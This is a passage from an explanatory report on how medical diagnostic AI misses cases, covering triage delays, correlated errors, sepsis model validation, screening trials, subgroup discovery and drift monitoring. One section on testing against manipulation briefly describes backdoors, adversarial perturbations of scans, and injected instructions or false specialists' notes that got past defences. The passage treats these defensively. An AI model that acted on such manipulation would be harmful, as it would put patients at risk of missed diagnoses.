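When AI sorts the worklist, the extra wait for a missed urgent case depends on how many scans move ahead of it. Suppose 100 scans are waiting and each takes three minutes to read. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, an urgent scan waits for half the queue on average, or 150 minutes. If the AI moves 20 scans to the front, an urgent scan among them waits an average of 30 minutes. An urgent scan that the AI misses waits for all 20 and, on average, half of the other 80, or 180 minutes. In a busy hospital, newly flagged scans would keep moving ahead of it. A maximum waiting time for each scan would limit the delay.

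The time savings for flagged patients can be large. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 to 19 minutes. But in an older study, *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, the reduction in time was not statistically significant for emergency scans. A median for flagged or detected cases doesn't show how long the missed ones waited. Reading scans in order of arrival is also risky, because the referring doctor's note on urgency is often incomplete or ambiguous, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*.

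When AI clears normal scans without a human reader, the joint miss rate is the model's miss rate. In the example above, removing the doctors would reduce the number of rare-form patients found from 23 to 5.

The argument for doing so is that X-rays otherwise often wait a long time for a report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article from 2026, puts the country's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimates that 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. It proposes that clinicians could still ask a radiologist to review an X-ray the AI had cleared. That would help when the patient's symptoms contradict the report, but it would help less with an early cancer that causes no symptoms.

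*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, and warns that seeing so many normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss the abnormal ones.

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (2026) tested a Siemens product on 990 lung scans and calculated that it could have spared doctors 49% of the reading. The product missed or underrated lesions that needed attention on 29 scans, a false negative rate of 14%. None of the cancers treated during the study was on those scans, and all 29 counted as negative under newer criteria. These results are reassuring, but a pilot this small includes too few cancers to rule out that the product systematically misses one type.

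### The same miss in many hospitals

A patient whose condition one hospital misses can normally seek a second opinion. If three hospitals use models that each miss 10% of cases independently, all three will miss one in 1,000 patients with the condition. If they use the same model on the same scan, all three will miss 100 in 1,000, unless their thresholds differ or their doctors catch some of the missed cases.

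Different models can also fail on the same inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared three commercial AI systems on each of 11 datasets of images, speech and text. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9%. In every dataset, joint failures were more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

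Updates didn't help these cases much. When a system improved, on average only 10% of the improvement was on items that both its rivals got wrong, although these made up 27% of the items it could have improved on. One update corrected 78 joint failures and created 78 new ones.

None of those datasets was medical, so Toups and colleagues also examined 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results, using two models and two dermatologists. The models' errors coincided more often than they would if independent, and the dermatologists' coincided even more. A second human opinion may therefore be less independent than patients assume. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. The models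 therefore seem to share a weakness on dark skin that the dermatologists don't have, perhaps because both models were trained on too few images of it.

Later work suggests that buying from different companies is only a partial remedy. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested combinations of image-reading networks that outline organs and tumours. They converted the average correlation ρ between the failures of M models into an effective number of independent models:

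M_eff = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ].

Four different networks were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task. Models built on the same pretrained network were the most alike. These were research models, and "failure" meant a score in roughly the worst third, so the numbers may not apply to disease missed by commercial products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in general knowledge questions. On one leaderboard, when two language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

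Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that even unrelated models will fail together on hard questions. When they adjusted for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between language models disappeared. But when the models are too alike, their method counts a shared blind spot as a difficult question and so understates the similarity. Choi and colleagues roughly adjusted for difficulty and found that models sharing a pretrained network still failed together more than others did.

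Several models may miss the same tumour because it is too faint for any reader to see, in which case the patient needs a sharper image or a different test. They may also miss it because they share a blind spot, and then a doctor or a model trained on other patients might find it. There is little direct evidence on which cause is more common in medicine, and even *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a theoretical paper on the effects of everyone using one algorithm, leaves medicine to future work.

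*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) reports that three products each found more suspected lung cancers than the human first readers, but did worse as the lesions became harder to see. A second product may therefore miss the same cases as the first, even if it comes from a different manufacturer or has a higher average accuracy. A hospital that buys one as a safeguard should test it on the cases the first product missed.

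## Clinical validation before use

Developers and hospitals can test a model for blind spots before anyone relies on it. The table lists five common kinds of test, ordered from least to most like ordinary care.

| Test | What it adds | Systematic misses it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Patients from the development collection whom the model didn't train on | Any caused by a shortcut or wrong labels throughout the collection |
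| External validation | Patients from other places or periods | Subtypes without their own label, and shortcuts that work in both places |
| Reader study | Clinicians who use the model's output on chosen cases | Subtypes that the researchers didn't include |
| Silent trial | Live data from the hospital that plans to use the model | Disease that the hospital's doctors also overlook |
| Randomised trial | A fair comparison of what happens to patients with and without the model | Subtypes too rare to affect the total |

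A large trial gives stronger evidence than a test on stored scans about whether a model helps patients overall, but it is not always better at revealing systematic misses. A cheap test on stored scans can expose such a miss if it includes enough examples of the affected subtype, while the same miss may not show up in the overall results of a trial of 100,000 people.

Held-out data mainly show whether the model has learned patterns that hold beyond its training cases. A shortcut works as well on held-out patients as on training patients, which is why the collapsed-lung model's overall AUROC looked good until a radiologist checked for chest drains. External validation can expose a shortcut if the misleading clue is absent at the other hospital or is linked to different diagnoses there. This is why the pneumonia models that had learned to recognise hospitals did worse in Indiana.

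In a reader study, clinicians read the same cases with and without the model. The researchers choose the cases, so they can include far more examples of a rare form of a disease than a clinic would see in a year. Taib and colleagues did something similar by including 14 cancers that the software had missed. This is a good way to test whether clinicians catch a known failure, but it can't show how often the failure happens, and it helps little with failures nobody has noticed.

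### What outside testing found in a sepsis model

The best-known external validation concerns software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software used in many American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Its AUROC was 0.63.

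Elsewhere, results ranged from an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Missing a case of sepsis is particularly dangerous in these hospitals.

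University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The original model counted antibiotics among its warning signs, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Patients whose sepsis no doctor suspected would lack that sign, so the model would tend to miss those who most needed a second opinion.

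Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. It also fell much less than the original's, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review that found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the Epic sepsis model, but Epic replied that most of the reviewed studies tested its first-generation models.

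Wong and colleagues compared the hospitals by choosing, for each site, the threshold at which the model found 60% of sepsis patients. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis patients.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If all of these cases count as missed, the model found 42% to 54% of cases. Doctors presumably suspected an infection in many of these patients already, so an alert might have added little. Still, a hospital should know that the software can't help with a patient who arrives septic and has had no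 blood test.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Retraining has made outside evaluations harder to apply, because each hospital now has a slightly different model. If a hospital's records understate sepsis in one group of patients, retraining can teach the model that error, and a good result from another hospital would not show this.

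A silent trial at the hospital itself deals with part of this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran version 2 of a sepsis prediction model for more than five months at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians didn't see the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 visits, using the definition of sepsis that the group had used to train it.

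For patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases, the figure was only 0.75. The overall figure was higher because in about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below patients who were visibly ill. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants help with its admitted patients.

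### Cancers that surface between screenings

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read each of the rest. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

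The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which the researchers counted until a woman's next screening, or for two years after her final one. Nobody could have seen some of these tumours at screening, but random assignment should give both groups about the same number of them. A large difference between the groups would therefore probably be due to the screening method.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. AusDoc's headline overstates the results, which are also compatible with no change or a moderate increase.

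Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The improvement in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78%.

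The results for aggressive cancers are mildly reassuring. Screening with AI was followed by 43 interval cancers of types other than luminal A, the slow-growing type, compared with 59 without AI. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The gain in sensitivity didn't extend to in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue.

MASAI is good evidence that this combination of software and radiologists is at least not much worse than two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. It doesn't show what the software would miss alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It is also weak evidence about rare types of cancer. If 5% of the roughly 420 cancers in the AI group were of one rare type, there would be only 21. If the combination led to ten more interval cancers of that type and ten fewer of the common ones, the main result would be the same.

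Britain's EDITH trial is about six times as large. The original plan was to start in April 2025 and test five AI systems at 30 sites, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of the 30 sites. There are no results yet.

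The researchers plan to include 660,000 women in three groups, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH*. In the standard group, two experts read the mammograms. In another group, the AI looks for cancers after an expert has read the images, and in the third it first sorts women into high and low risk. A human expert reads every mammogram. Each centre begins with a start-up phase in which two experts work as usual while the AI runs, according to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This gives the researchers a chance to catch a badly set threshold, like the one that would have recalled nearly half the women in Scotland.

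EDITH's primary outcomes are how many cancers the screening detects and how many women it recalls, neither of which directly measures missed cancers. The researchers will follow the women for four more years to find later cancers, but this evidence will come long after the first results. The number of women screened with each product may also be modest. If the trial still uses five products and divides the women equally, each combination of product and way of using it will include about 44,000 women, fewer than either group of MASAI.

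### How many patients a test needs

Suppose researchers want to measure how well a model detects the rare form of disease in the earlier example. If the true sensitivity is p, the number of rare-form patients needed to estimate it to within d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

For a sensitivity of 92% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.92 × 0.08/0.05², or about 113 patients with the rare form. One diseased patient in 20 has this form, so the researchers would need about 2,260 diseased patients to find 113 with it. If 1% of people who have the scan are ill, they would need about 226,000 scans.

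A test can be much smaller if it only needs to detect a collapse in sensitivity. Suppose researchers collect ten patients with the rare form and raise an alarm if the model finds four or fewer. If sensitivity has fallen to 10%, they will raise the alarm 99.8% of the time. If it is still 92%, they will raise a false alarm about once in 24,000 tests. Ten cases would not reveal a smaller decline, because a model with a sensitivity of 80% would still find about eight of them.

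The researchers don't need to wait for ten such patients. If the rare form has a name and pathologists record it, a hospital can search its archive for scans from patients who had it. These patients may not be typical, since each was eventually diagnosed, but they are enough to expose a failure this severe.

A large dataset doesn't replace this kind of search. Dutta and colleagues' data covered nearly 200,000 visits but included only one case of sepsis among 1,397 women admitted from obstetrics. The results therefore can't show whether the model would find sepsis in pregnancy or after childbirth, which a hospital would want to know. Someone first has to realise that the group needs checking, and for a subtype without a name or a label, that is much harder than collecting ten scans.

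### Searching for subgroups without labels

Experts can add the missing labels. They list the forms a disease takes and sort the test cases into them, as a radiologist did with the hip fractures. This takes experts a lot of time and covers only the subtypes they thought to list.

Reviewing the model's errors is often quicker. In the running example, the failing model misses 76 patients with the common form and 45 with the rare one. The rare form accounts for 5% of patients but 37% of misses, so a doctor who reviews 20 missed cases should see about seven with the rare form. This works if the rare cases visibly share a feature, as the collapsed lungs without drains did. People can see patterns in chance results, so the reviewer should check any suspected pattern on new patients.

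Clustering algorithms can sort the cases when nobody knows what to look for. Bissoto and colleagues used one in their October 2026 study of enlarged hearts. A separate, general-purpose image model first turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, z, that described its appearance. The algorithm then combined these with the heart model's prediction, ŷ, and chose groups S that maximised

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

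where i runs over the images and j over the groups. In plain terms, it looked for groups whose members resembled one another and received similar predictions. The number γ controls how much the predictions count. The algorithm didn't use the diagnoses to form the groups, so a hospital could also run it on new, undiagnosed patients.

It produced the 15 groups described earlier, whose sensitivities varied much more than those of groups defined by recorded traits. After correction for multiple comparisons, sensitivity in seven of the groups still differed significantly from that of the other patients. One group with a sensitivity of 0.22 had no strong association with anything in the records. Two others had similar recorded characteristics but sensitivities of 0.15 and 0.39, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

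A group can be useful even if nobody can explain it. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in such a group to a specialist instead of relying on the model. This is possible because the algorithm can assign a new X-ray to a group. A lower threshold for the group might also help. In the unexplained group with a sensitivity of 0.22, most sick patients scored below the shared threshold of 0.5, but the AUROC was 0.82, so the model still ranked sick patients above healthy ones fairly well.

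The groups a search finds depend on the tools used. When the researchers described the X-rays with an image model trained on medical material, the algorithm found a group of older patients for whom sensitivity was 0.17 but no longer picked out men with a high body-mass index. A single search may therefore miss a weakness that another would find. Retraining the model to do better on one group where it performed poorly raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 70.0% to 73.2% on patients with pacemakers, but this result is inconclusive because there were only 200 such images.

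A search for the groups of images on which a model fails is hard to check for completeness, because nobody knows the right groups. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, avoided this problem by creating models with known faults. They trained one model to associate tubes and other devices with the absence of a collapsed lung, another on very few side views of enlarged hearts, and a third with wrong labels on 30% of the abnormal frontal X-rays. They then counted how many of the ten most typical images in a discovered group had the feature linked to the fault.

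| Planted fault | All the model's errors, without grouping | Groups based on images | Best combination of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading clue | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Rare view | 30% | 62% | 91% |
| Wrong labels | 67% | 67% | 74% |

Wrong labels were the hardest fault to find. Grouping by image did no better than looking at all the errors together, and some other combinations did worse. The 91% for the rare view isn't surprising, because the algorithm had each image's stored technical data, which recorded the view.

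Real searches will probably do worse than this. The neglected group made up 20% of each test set, compared with 5% of diseased patients in the running example. Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm form up to five groups and reported the one that best matched the planted fault. An auditor who doesn't know the fault can't choose that way and would have to investigate every group.

Developers sometimes know which patient groups they want to compare but lack the records to identify them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates traits such as age, sex and image quality from the image itself, using a small set of patients with complete records to correct the estimates. Training with the estimated groups improved accuracy for the worst-off group in 14 of 15 comparisons, but in the other it fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. The method can fill gaps in a hospital's records, but it can't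 reveal a subtype that isn't on the list of traits.

### When the experts miss the disease too

All of these searches measure errors against the test labels. Suppose the experts who labelled the scans in the running example recognised only ten of the 50 patients with the rare form, including the five the model found, and labelled the other 40 healthy. Measured sensitivity for the rare form would be 50% instead of 10%. Overall sensitivity would be 879/960, or 91.6%, almost the same as the 92% before the model failed. A doctor who reviewed the recorded misses would see five patients with the rare form instead of 45.

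Sepsis labels have a similar weakness. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture to look for infection and the patient had received antibiotics. A patient whose infection no doctor suspected would count as healthy, and if the model missed them too, its miss would count as a correct answer. The reported sensitivity therefore applies only to sepsis that doctors eventually recognised.

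Experts may also disagree about how to define a disease. Dutta and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores under three official definitions of sepsis, and the number of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. One of the 2021 evaluation's researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be meaningful to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Before comparing two products' figures, a buyer should therefore ask how each developer defined the disease.

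As with label audits, the best remedy is evidence from outside the original scan, such as a biopsy, a CT scan after an X-ray, or a later entry in a cancer registry. But doctors mostly order biopsies and CT scans for patients who already look ill, so researchers would learn more by giving a better test to a random sample of patients the model cleared.

This would be expensive. In the version of the running example where one patient in ten is ill, a random sample of 500 cleared patients would include about seven the model had missed, and about three of those would have the rare form. There would be fewer with a rarer disease. The extra test may also expose people who are nearly all healthy to some risk, such as the radiation from a CT scan. Following everyone through a registry is cheaper and safer, but it takes years and can't show which later cancers were already visible.

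### Tests against manipulation

Testing on clean data can't reveal a backdoor, because the trigger is absent, and a random sample of scans will almost never contain a perturbation computed to fool the model. Testers therefore have to create attacks themselves. They can perturb copies of the test scans, add misleading text to copies of the records, and compare how many sick patients the model misses with and without these changes. They can also check whether the hospital's system rejects a scan that no longer matches its digital signature.

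These tests add an estimate of how badly the model can fail under deliberate attack. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this, as the attacks on the retinal model showed. Testers should report misses separately for each disease and subtype, because an attack that rarely works overall might work nearly every time on faint tumours.

Passing a test against one attack does not show that a diagnostic AI can resist others. If testers try an attack on 300 scans from sick patients and it never succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the same attack would succeed on fewer than 1% of similar scans, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Tests on a random sample of patients support predictions about future patients because both come from roughly the same population. Future attacks do not come from such a population, and a person who knows what the testers tried can choose something else. For example, the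 defences that Sakib and colleagues combined would have passed a test that used only injected instructions, but they often failed against false notes about specialists' opinions.

For some models, developers can prove that no change to a scan below a certain size will alter the output, including changes nobody has thought of. Such a proof doesn't cover an erased tumour, which changes the image by more than the limit, or false training labels, which can make the model reliably wrong without any change to the scan. A useful test report therefore states which attacks the testers tried, how much they knew about the model, how large a change they allowed and how many attempts they made.

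## Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes every test before deployment can still start to miss diagnoses a year later. Drift monitoring uses repeated statistical tests to compare a deployed model's inputs, outputs or accuracy with those from a reference period.

Missed diagnoses are the hardest errors to monitor. Doctors seldom order another test after a model clears a sick patient, so they learn of the mistake late or never. When a model flags a healthy patient, the next test usually exposes the mistake within days or weeks.

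A hospital's own records therefore overstate the model's sensitivity. Suppose a hospital reads 20,000 scans a year, 1% of them from patients with the disease in the running example, and 5% of those 200 patients have the rare form. If the model stops recognising the rare form and nobody rereads the scans it clears, misses of that form rise from 0.8 to 9 a year. True sensitivity falls from 92% to 88%, but if the hospital discovers only one miss in five, its records show a fall from 98% to 97%.

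### What a hospital can watch

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor, because the hospital has every scan as soon as the machine takes it. A change in the images can reveal a new scanner, a new protocol or a different group of patients, but not whether the model now misses more cases of disease.

A hospital can see the model's outputs immediately. If the model used to flag 10% of scans and now flags 5%, something that affects its outputs has changed. But the hospital can't tell from the outputs alone whether fewer patients are ill or the model is missing more cases.

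Monitoring accuracy is the only way to measure missed conditions directly, but it requires knowing patients' actual diagnoses. Ordinary quality-control charts work best when the diagnosis follows soon after the AI's prediction. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* therefore rejects these charts and compares the distribution of the AI's results with a known distribution.

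Some hospitals could get quick labels by running software over radiologists' reports. But a change in patients or in how doctors write can affect this software too. And if a radiologist accepted the AI's false "normal", the report will contain the same error. Even with correct labels, a hospital needs to track each patient group separately, as *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, advises.

### Comparing new images with old ones

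A common way to compare two sets of images is a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A function k then scores how similar two lists are, from 1 for identical ones down to nearly 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are random images from the reference period and y and y′ are random new images,

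MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average. If nothing has changed, an old image resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the terms cancel. If the images have changed, similarity within each set exceeds similarity between the sets, and the result is positive.

Chance alone also makes the estimate differ slightly from zero, so the software shuffles all the images into two random sets, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the software raises an alarm. The same test works on the model's outputs if its scores replace the descriptions of the images.

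Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection with a model for identifying 14 findings, using 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's average AUROC barely changed, but a test that combined image descriptions with the model's scores detected the shift in the data after a delay. The same test also detected the end of the first wave.

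The flat AUROC was not good evidence that the model was safe. It was an average over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19, so it couldn't show directly whether the model was classifying patients with the new disease as normal.

In other experiments, Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients artificially. The combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% before it detected a shift towards patients over 65. The researchers don't know why. They warn that such a test could protect some groups of patients better than others.

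With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected an added 40% of male patients, but with 500 it detected no change in the share of men, however large. COVID-19 must have changed the X-rays much more than the share of men did, because the test detected it with 500 images in each set. The hospital in the running example would need about ten weeks to collect 4,000 scans.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three tests on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. The model for diabetic eye disease had an overall sensitivity of 0.66, ranging from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure came from only 261 images. The model could therefore perform much worse in a clinic serving mainly one group than the average suggests.

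The best test used a second network trained to tell old images from new ones. If the network did better than chance on images it hadn't seen, the two sets differed. With 500 images from each set for training and 500 for testing, the test always detected a switch to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye diseases. A switch to women only was much harder to detect, because people can't see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. Even with 30,000 training images, the test detected that switch only 79% of the time.

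These changes were extreme, since every new image came from a single group. When Koch and colleagues made the change in image quality weaker, all three tests detected it less often. A shift that affects one patient in 2,000, like the rare form in the running example, is far weaker than any they tried.

In the same results, the model's sensitivity to diabetic eye disease was 0.82 in patients with other eye diseases and 0.58 in those without. A clinic that switched entirely to patients with other eye diseases would therefore get an alarm even though the model missed a smaller share of the patients with diabetic eye disease.

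### When an alarm means harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shifts that a test can detect from shifts that make predictions worse. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, and gave them to two public models. A monitor that tracked image descriptions raised an alarm in 97% of the comparisons, and one that tracked the models' outputs raised an alarm in 52%.

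The researchers then tested a change that couldn't do any harm. The last step of each model computes its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 numbers describing the image and W and b are fixed. Adding to h a list δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs the same, however large δ is. The monitor of image descriptions raised an alarm in all six such tests, while the output monitor correctly raised none.

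An output monitor can also catch changes that a monitor of image descriptions misses. In two further models, the researchers shifted the outputs directly, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The output monitor caught the four largest of the six shifts, but the monitor of image descriptions caught none. The latter also could not detect changes outside the 64 summary numbers it used, as the researchers showed by constructing such a change.

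The most useful monitor depends on the kind of harm. The change in average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened. Estimates based on this change had a typical error less than half that of a simple guess based on other kinds of alteration. A measure based on image descriptions was a better guide to losses in AUROC or in performance at a fixed threshold.

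This is persuasive evidence that an alarm does not always mean a decline in accuracy, but weaker evidence of how often real alarms are harmless. The alterations were artificial, and the two main models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these X-rays, below the minimum the researchers had set beforehand. The two other models had AUROCs above 0.76 and gave the same result for the harmless change.

Alarms about changes in a model's inputs can still be useful. Fernández-Narro and colleagues grouped years of hospital records by similarity alone. The records split at the point where the diagnosis codes changed, and their models' performance split into matching periods.

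### Charts that add up small deviations

Comparing one month with another can overlook a small change that persists. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from each scan. Let P₀ be the probability of a result when the model is working normally and P₁ its probability under the failure the hospital is looking for. After scan t, with result r, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[P₁(r)/P₀(r)]),

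and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose the model normally flags 10% of scans, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag halve, which would reduce the share to 5.3%. Each cleared scan adds 0.05 to a running total and each flagged scan subtracts 0.64. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the odds halve, it climbs by about 0.015 per scan on average.

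Raising the limit, h, reduces false alarms but delays detection. The average gap between false alarms is at least e^h scans, so h = 9.9 guarantees an average gap of about 20,000 scans, or a year's worth. The delay in detecting a real failure is roughly h divided by the chart's average climb per scan. The table shows this delay in the best case, where the chart was designed for exactly the failure that occurs.

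| Failure | What the chart counts | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier scanner update, which cuts flags from 339 to 115 per 1,000 | Flagged scans | 74 | 1–2 days |
| Odds of a flag halve from the normal 10% | Flagged scans | 670 | 12 days |
| Model stops recognising the rare form | Flagged scans | 11 million | Over 500 years |
| Model stops recognising the rare form | Misses among patients known to have the rare form | 5 | 6 months, plus the wait for diagnoses |

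When the model stops recognising the rare form, the hospital gets about eight fewer flags a year out of 2,164. Chance alone moves that total by about 44 in a typical year, and using a different chart can't fix this. To detect the problem, the hospital has to find out which patients had the rare form.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested CUSUM charts on two commercial chest X-ray products at two large NHS trusts. They processed 898 X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. Each trust kept its images on site and shared only summary results. The charts compared each AI finding with the rate expected for a patient of that age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds.

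Most findings were stable. One product began reporting more of one kind of lung opacity and fewer cases of two changes in the aorta, and the other began reporting more masses in the middle of the chest. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm. A product with 20 findings, each needing two charts, would produce about two false alarms. The researchers didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether any real change had caused misses.

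The system also marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of those had a real problem such as poor positioning or a medical device in view. The count of 78 is not very informative, because the rule for "unusual" was set to catch roughly the most extreme tenth of images.

Luis and colleagues also monitored the people using the AI. Over ten sessions, four readers at one trust became more likely to accept the AI's findings, while agreement at the other trust stayed flat. The increase could reflect automation bias or justified confidence in the AI, and the researchers couldn't tell which without knowing the correct diagnoses.

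The study's monitoring platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second trust's data, so all the results on images and AI findings come from one trust. Cancers can take years to surface, and a hospital that deletes its AI scores after a month can't use them to investigate a cancer that surfaces later. The study simulated monitoring on stored X-rays, and some of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

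### One hospital and fifty

If a single hospital had nine rare-form misses a year and one in five came to light, staff would learn of about two. They would also learn of about three misses of the common form, as before. The total would rise from roughly three to five, but even at the old rate, five or more would come to light by chance in about one year in five.

If 50 such hospitals use the same model and pool their reports, they eventually learn of 90 rare-form misses a year instead of the normal eight. Even if nobody records the subtype, the total number of reported misses rises from 160 to about 240, an increase far larger than the usual variation of about 13.

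Pooling doesn't remove the wait for diagnoses, but it makes the early ones count. Suppose the time from scan to correct diagnosis follows an exponential distribution with an average of τ years. If a failure adds r misses a year that will eventually come to light, then after t years the number already known is

r[t − τ(1 − e^(−t/τ))].

With τ = 2, the 50 hospitals would together know of about 25 rare-form misses by the end of the first year instead of the usual eight, enough for an alarm. A single hospital would know of half a case on average. By the end of that year, though, the model would have missed 450 patients with the rare form across the 50 hospitals.

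Pooling reports works well for a fault that all the hospitals share, such as a bad update from the manufacturer, but it can hide a local fault. If a new scanner causes the failure at only one hospital, the shared registry gains fewer than two reports a year. Reports therefore need to include the scanner, its software version and the model version, so that analysts can compare cases with the same equipment and software.

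### Finding the missing answers

A hospital can look for missed diagnoses before they come to light on their own. The table compares several ways to do this, using the same example.

| Method | Rare-form misses found in a year's scans | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for reports | About 2 of 9 | Often years later | Too few to show a pattern |
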